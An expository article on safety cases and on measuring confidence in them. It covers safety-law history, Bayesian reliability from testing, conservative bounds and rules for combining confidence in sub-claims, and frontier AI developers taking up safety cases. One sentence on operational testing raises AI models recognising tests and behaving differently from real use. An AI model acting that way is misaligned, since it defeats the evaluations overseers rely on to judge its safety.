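# Probability and defeaters as measures of confidence in safety cases

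## What a safety case is and what confidence in it means

A safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear reactors, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show regulators that their systems are safe enough to run. Engineers use the same method to argue for other properties, such as security or reliability, and call the result an "assurance case".

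A safety case is almost never a proof, because testers cannot try every input, analysts rely on assumptions about the environment, and people make mistakes in reasoning. Anyone who has to act on a case must therefore judge how far to believe it. Confidence in a claim means how strongly the case justifies believing it, and engineers disagree about whether a number can express that confidence.

### From rules to arguments

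British safety law used to mainly prescribe specific precautions. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) gives an example from 1862, when the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the only mineshaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Such a rule is easy to understand and enforce, but it responds to an accident that has already happened.

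By 1972, when a committee under Lord Robens reviewed the field, Britain had 30 Acts and 500 sets of regulations on safety at work. According to Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, the committee saw two faults in prescriptive rules. They encouraged people to comply without thinking, and they took so long to pass that many were out of date by the time they took effect or soon after. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces the alternative to two principles. The first is that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it, so the law should set goals and let them choose the methods. The second is that controls should be "reasonably practicable", meaning proportionate to the risk, with cost taken into account.

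The idea became law after several major accidents. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy followed in 1976. Regulations in 1984 required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to show in writing that they had identified and controlled their major hazards. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and 167 people died. Cullen led the inquiry, and on his recommendation regulations in 1992 made it unlawful to run an offshore installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case. An operator who then departed from the procedures in its own case could be prosecuted. Rushby (2015) says in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. This before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of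 everything else the industry changed after Piper Alpha.

The nuclear industry began writing safety cases earlier, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made them compulsory. These early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. According to Rushby, British engineers in the late 1970s were preparing a case for an American reactor type whose emergency shutdown depended on computers, and they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the safety goals. In the 1990s practitioners also asked for the argument's structure to be visible, because reviewers were having to extract it from pages of prose.

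### Why AI developers have taken it up

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, began turning to safety cases in about 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Safety cases appealed partly because developers had few alternatives. A maker of aircraft software can follow a standard that sets how much rigour each level of risk requires. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found no such standard for frontier AI, so each developer has to work out how much assurance is enough.

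Official and commercial interest grew during 2026. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security. Its chapter on gaps in regulation has sections on pre-release safety evidence and independent verification of safety claims.

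Safety cases may not transfer well to AI. Established practice relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes generative AI as lacking all three. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for having mostly tried to justify a finished model at release. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many. If AI developers leave out the practices that made safety cases work in other industries, the record of those industries gives little reason to trust an AI safety case.

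### Claims, evidence and inference

The top claim of a modern safety case is its overall conclusion. Sub-claims support the top claim, and evidence supports the sub-claims. An inference links each level to the one above and needs its own justification. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra derive this scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated the facts behind a conclusion from the general principle that justifies drawing the conclusion from them. Engineers usually draw the structure as a diagram, in a notation such as Claims-Argument-Evidence or Goal Structuring Notation.

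Suppose a chemical plant has an automatic system that must shut the plant down whenever the temperature passes 500 degrees. The top claim is that, in this plant, the system will fail on fewer than one in a thousand of the occasions it is needed. A very small safety case might support this claim with three sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors report the temperature accurately enough | Calibration records and an analysis of sensor error |
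| The software sends the shutdown signal when the reading passes 500 | Test results and an automated inspection of the code |
| The valves close in time once the signal arrives | Timed trials on the installed equipment |

The inference from these sub-claims to the top claim is that a shutdown consists entirely of sensing, deciding and acting, so if each step is reliable enough, the shutdown is too. A reviewer can challenge the case in several places. The calibration records may be wrong. The tests may be genuine but use temperature patterns that never occur in the plant, so they support the software sub-claim only weakly. Or all three sub-claims may be true but the top claim false, because a fire that overheats the plant also cuts power to the valves and nobody considered the power supply.

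That last possibility depends on the kind of inference. True premises guarantee the conclusion in a deductive step but only make it likely in an inductive one. Rushby would like every step above the evidence to be deductive, so that all the uncertainty is in the evidence, where assessors can weigh it. In the example, this would mean adding a sub-claim that nothing else can stop a shutdown and finding evidence for it. Rushby concedes that current practice expects only inductive steps and that the stricter demand may not be feasible.

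Bishop and colleagues also recommend separating claims about the system, such as that it responds in time, from claims about the safety case itself, such as that the evidence is good or that the argument covers the right components. They put the two kinds of claims into separate trees, which correspond to two kinds of uncertainty.

### Two uncertainties in one sentence

An assessor of the shutdown system might say, "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a thousand." This statement contains two probabilities. One in a thousand is a bound on the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The 95% is how strongly the assessor believes that the bound holds, given the tests, the analysis and the assumptions behind them.

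Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish "uncertainty-in-the-world" from uncertainty in the assessment, and think that engineers have long neglected the second. The two are usually called aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Some software specialists resisted even the first, arguing that reliability was meaningless for programs because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time they recur. The accepted reply was that nobody knows beforehand which circumstances cause failure or when they will arise.

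Different work reduces each uncertainty. Repairing a fault lowers the probability of failure on demand (pfd), whereas running more tests on an unchanged system changes only what the assessor can justifiably believe about the pfd.

If the pfd were exactly one in a thousand, the chance of meeting 3,000 independent demands without a failure would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. About 3,000 failure-free demands therefore justify the 95% confidence stated above, for an assessor who began by treating every value of the pfd as equally likely. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, gives 4,602 demands for 99% confidence. The same 4,602 demands also support a bound of 0.5 failures per thousand demands with 90% confidence, or 0.15 per thousand with 50%. Because the same evidence supports many such pairs, a bound on the pfd means little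 without a stated confidence. Littlewood asks whether anyone would fly in an aircraft whose regulator was 0.1% confident that the flight software had met its target.

Regulators do accept weaker claims in exchange for greater confidence, often informally. For the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, they lacked sufficient confidence in a probability of failure on demand of one in ten thousand and accepted one in a thousand instead. Littlewood worries that later calculations may treat the weaker figure as true. If the regulator is 90% confident in it, those calculations ignore the remaining 10% of doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues report a proposal to account for this doubt. British nuclear regulation asks for a failure rate as low as reasonably practicable, and a study group suggested also requiring assessors to be as confident as reasonably practicable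 that the stated rate is true. Nobody had adopted the suggestion by 2007.

The calculations from testing also assume that the test demands resemble real ones and that someone would notice a failure. Doubt about either assumption is doubt about the argument, and no number of successful tests removes it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that a thorough assessment can be badly wrong.

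AI safety cases tend to hide the distinction between the probability of harm and confidence in a claim, because their top claims usually have a yes-or-no form. Barrett and colleagues examine the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Risk already includes a probability of harm, and the probability that the claim is correct is a separate question. They compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and has been right on 95% of such occasions. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecaster's method, based on past results, whatever the forecast says. The comparison somewhat overstates how well a safety assessor can measure reliability, since a forecaster can check a prediction every day, while the developer of a new kind of AI system has few past cases to score.

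### Degree of belief and the likelihood ratio

A probability such as the assessor's 95% is a degree of belief: a number between 0, for certainty that a claim is false, and 1, for certainty that it is true. It measures no frequency in the world, and two reasonable people may start from different values. Bayes' theorem fixes how each of them should revise that value when evidence arrives. For a claim C and evidence E, with P(C | E) meaning the probability of C given E, the theorem is:

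P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

The calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003). This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

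In the shutdown software example, the claim might be that the software contains no fault that could block the signal. Based on past projects, the assessor starts with 80% confidence in it, or odds of 4 to 1. An automated inspection of the code then finds nothing wrong. If sound software gets a clean result 95% of the time and faulty software 19% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.19 = 5. The odds rise to 20 to 1, and the assessor's confidence becomes 20/21, or about 95%.

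Now suppose that the inspection is a poor one and that faulty software also passes it 76% of the time. The clean report may look exactly the same, but the ratio falls to 1.25 and confidence reaches only 83%. A colleague who began at 50% would also end at 83%, but with the good inspection. Two people can agree on how strong the inspection is as evidence and still reach different conclusions because, under the theorem, their conclusions also depend on how confident they were beforehand.

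In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as one test of whether evidence can distinguish a true claim from a false one. If the evidence passes, they measure confidence by the claim's revised probability. The hard part in practice is estimating the ratio's denominator, which is the probability that a faulty system would have produced the same reassuring result.

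### Two answers to the same question

Methods for assessing confidence are broadly either quantitative or qualitative, a division that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) also makes. The quantitative tradition of Bloomfield and Littlewood expresses confidence as the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence and the doubts about the argument. Eliminative argumentation, a qualitative method, expresses it as a list of specific reasons for doubt, called defeaters, showing which ones the developers have removed and which remain.

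An assessor might report 95% confidence in the shutdown system, or might report that the developers have ruled out sensor drift and late valve closure but have not yet resolved doubts about the power supply. The percentage is easier to compare with a threshold, but the list makes it easier to decide what to work on next.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who want to use both probability and defeaters, cite a disaster in support of each. Officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the misunderstanding contributed to its failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had a specific worry about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on a numerical risk estimate that did not allow enough for unknowns.

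## Confidence as the probability that a claim is true

The argument for measuring confidence as a probability starts from the premise that evidence almost always leaves some doubt about a safety claim. Bloomfield and colleagues allow one exception, exhaustive testing, but very few systems are simple enough to test exhaustively.

The next premise is that this doubt is part of the risk. An assessor who accepts a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 but suspects that the true figure might be 0.1 should expect more failures than one who is sure of 0.001. Anyone deciding whether to use the system needs to know how large the doubt is, but a phrase like "fairly confident" cannot be used in a risk calculation. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that assessors should express doubt as a probability. They treat this probability as a degree of belief so that the same rules apply to test data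 and expert judgement, since a safety case usually contains both.

That conclusion is the easiest part to dispute, because someone can agree that doubt adds to risk and still deny that experts hold precise probabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that an expert may not have a complete set of beliefs about the pfd, so they ask for a single statement of confidence and work out the worst case consistent with it.

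The licensing of Sizewell B shows what can happen when confidence is not stated as a number. Regulators accepted a higher probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the protection system than originally required, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) asked how confident the assessors were in the new figure and how confident they needed to be, but found no clear answer to either question.

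### Why doubt raises the expected failure rate

Many industries sort safety functions into bands, which the international standard IEC 61508 calls safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, each level covers a tenfold range of average probability of failure on demand (pfd).

| Safety integrity level | Average pfd |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
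| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Suppose an assessor thinks that the most likely pfd is 0.003, which is in level 2. The true value cannot be below zero, but it could be ten or a hundred times higher than 0.003, so the range of values the assessor considers possible extends much further above 0.003 than below it. To simplify, suppose the assessor gives a 90% probability to a pfd of 0.003 and a 10% probability to a pfd of 0.1. The assessor's probability that the system will fail on the next demand is the mean of this distribution, 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0127, which is in level 1.

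Bloomfield and colleagues model such beliefs with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the pfd follows a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean and the most likely value are related by:

log₁₀(mean / most likely value) = 0.65σ²

When the most likely value is 0.003, the mean reaches 0.01 at a σ of about 0.9. At that spread, the assessor is about 67% confident that the system belongs in level 2 or better. If the assessor is any less confident, the mean falls in level 1, even though the most likely value is still 0.003. IEC 61508 requires 70% confidence in some hardware failure data, barely above this threshold. The exact threshold depends on the log-normal shape, but any distribution with a long enough upper tail has a mean above its most likely value.

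The model supports assessors' existing habit of treating a system as level 1 when the evidence points to level 2 but leaves real uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the claim by at least two levels when a case depends mostly on expert judgement and on having followed a prescribed development process.

The model also supports the principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable". Extra checking can rule out some of the values in the upper tail, which lowers the mean pfd even if nobody changes the system. Building confidence therefore counts as a way of making the failure rate as low as reasonably practicable. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the published report of the study group that discussed the principle, made a less specific recommendation that official guidance formally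 recognise the importance of confidence in risk assessments. According to Bishop and colleagues, by 2011 Britain's nuclear safety principles required independent "confidence-building" checks of software and its testing, but they still did not require a formal demonstration of confidence.

To see what experts' beliefs look like, Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts gave their judgements in four phases. They heard a 20-minute presentation, requested further information individually, saw everything the others had received, and then discussed their decisions together. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that it was in level 2 or better, but their mean pfd was 0.01, on the boundary with level 1. Both figures can be true if, for example, the pfd averages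 0.003 across the confident 90% of their belief and 0.073 across the other 10%.

An experiment in which twelve people judged one system can show that skewed beliefs occur, and Bloomfield and colleagues use it only to make that assumption more plausible. They did not compare the judgements with a measured failure rate, so the experiment cannot show whether the majority or the three doubters were closer to the truth. Analysing the doubters separately matters because very high estimates from a quarter of the panel would dominate an average.

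### The worst case behind a single statement

An expert who cannot describe a whole distribution may still be willing to say, "I have confidence 1 − x that the pfd is below y." Here x is the doubt and y is the claimed pfd. Many distributions fit this statement. The worst of them puts all the belief that the claim is true at y, the highest value the claim allows. It puts all the doubt at 1, meaning a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on a random demand is then:

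(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Whatever the expert's full beliefs are, they cannot imply a probability of failure higher than x + y − xy. An assessor can therefore use this value as the pfd in the safety case for a larger system and know that it is conservative.

Engineers had been reasoning informally in a similar way. If they needed a pfd of 0.001, they tried to show with high confidence that it was below 0.0001, and then treated the 0.001 figure as certain. The confidence this requires can be calculated from the bound. Setting x + y − xy equal to 0.001, with y at 0.0001, gives x = 0.0009 / 0.9999, or about 0.0009, so the engineers need 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim.

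| Claimed pfd (y) | Confidence needed to meet a target of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| 0.0001 | 99.91% |
| 0 (the system never fails) | 99.9% |

Claiming a lower pfd hardly helps, because the doubt alone must not exceed the target of 0.001. With 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.0001, for example, the bound is about 0.0101, ten times the target.

The demand becomes absurd for stricter targets. To meet a target of 0.00001, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They think real experts would probably never state such confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

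They accept that this strictly limits the use of the bound, but note that the bound is deliberately conservative because it assumes the system always fails if the claim is wrong. If the expert could show that the claim of 0.0001 was wrong by a factor of 100 at most, the assumed failure probability in that case would be 0.01 instead of 1, and about 91% confidence would meet the target of 0.001. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a limit on the error is harder to defend. They also suggest reducing the doubt with a separate line of argument or with operating experience. Bishop and colleagues later called the bound too conservative to be useful when it depends on prior belief alone, and worked out how much failure-free operation improves it.

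### What 4,603 successful tests show

About 3,000 failure-free tests support a pfd below 0.001 with 95% confidence, and the same calculation gives 4,603 tests for 99%. A system with a pfd of 0.001 passes n independent tests with probability 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% once n exceeds ln(0.01) / ln(0.999), or about 4,602.9.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, compare this with the Bayesian calculation. If an assessor starts by treating every pfd as equally likely, their degree of belief that the pfd is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ after n successes. This reaches 99% at 4,602 tests, one fewer than the classical calculation requires.

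Their paper grew out of discussions about a reactor protection system, for which the utility company offered to run 5,000 tests. Each test was a simulated demand on the system, meaning a sequence of sensor readings that should trigger a safe shutdown. For the calculation to hold, testers must draw the demands at random, with each kind as likely to appear in the tests as in real use. A set of cases that engineers chose because they looked difficult would not qualify, however large it was. Tests that the system can recognise and treat differently from real use would not qualify either, which is a concern with AI models. The outcome of one demand must also not affect the next, which was plausible for a reactor because its real demands come far apart. Finally, testers must be able to tell correctly whether each shutdown worked, and the parties agreed that they could.

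If the system fails a test, the engineers must fix the fault. A system that can start a new series of 4,603 tests after every failure will eventually pass by luck, however unreliable it is, so ignoring all the earlier successes is less cautious than it may seem. Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand so far, including the failure, and give the repair no credit for improving reliability. With one failure, their Bayesian calculation requires 6,635 demands in total. A failure on the 1,000th demand therefore leaves 5,635 more to complete without failure, while a failure on the 4,602nd leaves 2,033.

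Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence as near certainty. Someone who knows only that an assessor is 99% confident in a pfd below 0.001 must allow for a failure probability of up to 0.011, by the worst-case bound. For the assessor who started with equal belief in every pfd and saw 4,602 successes, the probability of failure on the next demand is 1/4,604, or about 0.0002. This is about fifty times smaller because the assessor's starting beliefs and test results determine how the remaining 1% of belief is spread, which the confidence statement alone doesn't specify.

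Testing alone cannot support much stricter targets. Passenger aircraft need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion flight hours. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calculates that demonstrating this rate by testing would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify reliability at this level. A 1998 report by Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield therefore advises that safety cases should not require more of software than the modest reliability that assessors can demonstrate.

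### Adding what the assessor believed before testing

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, aircraft makers can certify flight software because they have confidence in it before testing begins. Careful design, analysis and proof give them reason to think that it contains few or no critical faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such prior confidence with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Many prior distributions (complete sets of beliefs about the pfd) fit that statement, so the method applies Bayes' theorem to all of them and reports the least favourable result. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, value this approach partly because assessors don't have to add beliefs they cannot support just to make the mathematics work.

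Bishop and colleagues used it to improve the x + y − xy bound. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. Before any tests, the bound is about 0.0105. One successful test rules out the original worst case, a system that always fails. The worst case is then a lower pfd, which falls further with more successes. The next table gives the resulting bound on the probability of failure on the next demand, for experts who share the 99% confidence but differ in how strongly they believe the system is fault-free.

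| Failure-free demands | No stated belief in freedom from faults | 50% belief | 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Fifty successful tests remove most of the penalty for doubt. But without some belief that the system is fault-free, the bound can't fall below 0.0005 no matter how many tests succeed. The expert has said only that the pfd is probably below 0.0005, so the worst case keeps it at that value. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would find this too pessimistic after a long successful record. They also think experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple, formally checked system is entirely correct than whether a complex one has an extremely small pfd.

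Freedom from faults is especially useful for predicting long periods of operation, because a fault-free system will never fail, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, derive the chance of future success from the prior probability P that the software is fault-free. If faulty software would have a pfd of q, and the system has already handled t demands without failure, the chance that it will handle s more is:

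[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ⁺ˢ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵗ]

The assessor does not know q and therefore uses the value that makes the result smallest. This is an intermediate value, high enough to cause failures later but low enough to have plausibly caused none so far. If q were near 1, faulty software would almost certainly have failed already, so the successes would be nearly conclusive evidence that the system has no faults. If q were near 0, any faults would do little harm in future.

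For example, suppose a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without failure and will use it equally heavily for another year. If P is 50%, the worst case is a fault that had about a 41% chance of staying hidden during the first year. The chance of a second year without failure is then about 83%. If P is 90%, the worst-case chance is about 97%. As the prediction extends further ahead, the guaranteed chance falls towards P, because the past year becomes a small part of the total.

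Bloomfield and Rushby apply similar reasoning to aircraft. With 95% prior confidence that there are no critical faults, another 10n failure-free hours are likely after n hours without failure. When the aircraft enter service, the maker needs assurance only for the first few of them and the first few months. Experience with these aircraft can then support predictions for more flights. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin service.

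### Limits of conservative inference

An assessor still needs a source for the prior confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that software experts can judge such probabilities well, because people learn this skill by making many predictions and quickly seeing the results, as bookmakers do. The assessor could instead cite a developer's record of fault-free products, or the known share of faults that the developer's checks catch. Long and successful use makes it likely, but not certain, that the earlier products were fault-free or that all their faults were found, so a probability based on the record is itself uncertain.

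If the assessor has stated only a probability that the software is fault-free, one observed failure also reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. The software evidently has a fault, and the assessor has said nothing about how unreliable faulty software might be. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that further justified beliefs about the probability of failure on demand (pfd) can prevent this drop to zero.

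Salako and Muhammad also show that the familiar figure of 4,602 tests depends heavily on the assumption that every pfd is equally likely before testing. Under that assumption, 4,602 successes justify about 99% confidence that the system will survive its next 46 demands. They then keep only the probabilities that the assumption gives to three ranges of pfd: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and above one in ten thousand. With the worst prior distribution that fits these probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 successes. The tenfold increase comes entirely from dropping details of the original assumption that an assessor might have no evidence for.

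A result is also conservative only for a particular claim and a particular model of how failures occur. The prior distribution that gives the worst result for the next demand may not give the worst result for the next thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conditions in which tests influence one another and additional failure-free runs eventually reduce conservative confidence, because a cautious assessor can read them as evidence of a system that is not quite good enough. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assessors need not assume independence, by deriving conservative bounds from stated beliefs about how strongly the tests might be correlated.

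The records may also omit important information. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. If the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously.

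For very demanding targets, much of the confidence has to come from the prior belief. Salako, Strigini and Zhao give the example of showing, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure probability is below one in 100 million, roughly the rate of fatal accidents per mile for American drivers. An assessor who started out considering every rate equally likely would need about 300 million miles without a fatality. One who was already 90% confident that the rate was below one in ten billion would need only 75.5 million. Testing that prior belief to the same 95% standard by driving alone would take about 30 billion miles.

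## Combining confidence in the parts into confidence in the whole

How confident an assessor should be in the top claim of a safety case depends on their confidence in each supporting claim and on how those claims relate. Suppose the assessor of the shutdown system is 90% confident in the sensors, 85% in the software and 80% in the valves. If a shutdown needs all three, confidence in the whole system cannot exceed 80%. If the three figures instead came from separate checks of a single component, and any one check would be enough to establish that it works, confidence in that component could not be below 90%.

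Bloomfield and Rushby use these three values to compare rules for passing confidence up an argument. In the table, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the confidences in the sub-claims, and each doubt d is 1 − c.

| Rule | Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; dependence unknown | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | 0.55 |
| Product | All must be true; independent | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
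| Conditional chain | All must be true; each depends on the ones before | c₁ × (c₂ given 1) × (c₃ given 1 and 2) | 0.761 |
| Equal partition | Each covers an equal share of the possible circumstances | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted partition | Each covers a share w of the circumstances | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 |
| Containment | The strongest covers everything the others cover | largest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | 0.9 |
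| Diverse legs (product of doubts) | Each supports the whole claim; independent | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |

The weighted result uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chain uses conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95. Doubt about the parent claim falls from 45% in the top row to 0.3% in the bottom row, a factor of 150, though the confidence figures for the parts are the same in both.

### When every sub-claim must be true

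Adding the doubts is the safest rule for claims that must all be true, because it assumes the worst case, in which the three doubts never coincide and each adds its full amount to the chance that something is wrong. In the best case they coincide completely, and confidence equals that of the weakest sub-claim, 0.8. Any rule for such claims must give a value between these two limits, known as Fréchet bounds.

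If the sub-claims are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives the exact probability that all of them are true. If they build on one another, the assessor should instead multiply the probabilities of each sub-claim given that the earlier ones are true. Bloomfield and Rushby do this for an AI safety argument whose three sub-claims had confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, which gives about 22% confidence in the whole.

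They used to recommend multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim or adding up the doubts at every step, but now keep these methods for special cases because the resulting confidence shrinks as an argument grows. With 100 independent sub-claims at 99% each, multiplying gives 37% confidence and adding the doubts gives zero. In law, the same arithmetic is known as the "conjunction problem". If the sub-claims are independent and all 100 must be true, 37% is correct, so a low figure alone does not justify changing the rule. To justify a higher figure, an assessor needs to show that the doubts overlap or that the top claim can hold even if some sub-claims are false.

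### When sub-claims divide the doubt

In their newer method, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the ways in which the parent claim could be false and how many of them each sub-claim rules out. In a partition, each sub-claim covers a separate set of circumstances. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%.

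They then multiply by confidence in a "sideclaim", a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. Here the sideclaim is that the three parts are separate and complete. If the assessor is 99% confident in it, the result is 89.6%.

A weighted average is the right calculation when exactly one of the circumstances will occur, such as when the claim is about the next demand, but not when the parent claim requires every part to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby list the components of a larger system as a use of partitioning, but for the shutdown system an equal partition would give 85%. That is higher than the assessor's confidence in the valves, even though the system cannot shut the plant down without them.

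Diverse legs each address the whole parent claim by different means. For example, to show that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover instructions that should never run but that a fault could activate), engineers could both test the program and use static analysis, which examines code without running it. If testing gives 95% confidence, static analysis gives 90%, and their weaknesses are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

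The independence assumption matters most when the legs are weak. If two legs each give 49% confidence, multiplying the doubts leaves 26% doubt, or 74% confidence. But the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if both legs rule out exactly the same possibilities, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. An assessor who reports 74% is therefore assuming an amount of overlap that the two figures don't establish.

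Bloomfield and Rushby put the doubt about independence into the sideclaim. If the assessor is 90% confident that testing and static analysis are diverse enough, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get just under 90%. They take this to mean that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But the result is lower than the 95% that testing alone gave. If the only worry is that the legs overlap, the product is too low, because testing would still provide 95% even if static analysis added nothing. The containment rule gives the correct minimum in that case.

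### Arguments with more than one leg

Regulators and engineers used several lines of argument for the same claim long before anyone worked out how much confidence this adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this practice to building a safety system with two different channels, so that one still works if the other fails. The safety case for the Sizewell B protection software had two lines of argument, one about the quality of the design process and one about the finished product. A British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof with statistical testing.

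A second leg can help with a problem that further testing cannot solve. Let α be the doubt that remains after testing if all the assumptions behind the tests are true, and let p be the assessor's confidence in those assumptions. If the claim is taken to be false whenever an assumption fails, which is the cautious choice, then:

doubt in the claim ≤ α × p + (1 − p)

After about 4,600 failure-free demands, α, the doubt that remains even if the assumptions hold, is 1% for a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 0.001. If the assessor is 99% confident in the assumptions, the bound on total doubt is 1.99%, almost twice α. Further tests reduce α but cannot bring the bound below 1%, although adding an argument leg that relies on different assumptions might.

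Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs of an argument independent if their doubts multiply, so that two legs giving 90% confidence separately give 99% together. They think such independence is unlikely in practice, partly because the legs can bear on each other. For instance, a single failure during testing would refute a proof that the software has no faults. They also point out that more than a century of independent checking by physicists did not prevent overconfidence about the accuracy of measured constants such as the speed of light.

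Multiplying doubts can also count the assessor's starting beliefs twice. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident before seeing either leg, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each leg alone would raise this to 90%, or 9 to 1, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, Bayes' theorem gives odds of 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25 to 1, or about 95%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives a 1% doubt, or 99% confidence, which is too high because each 90% already includes the original 80%. If the assessor had started at 50% and each leg alone still gave 90%, the two methods would nearly agree.

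### When a second leg lowers confidence

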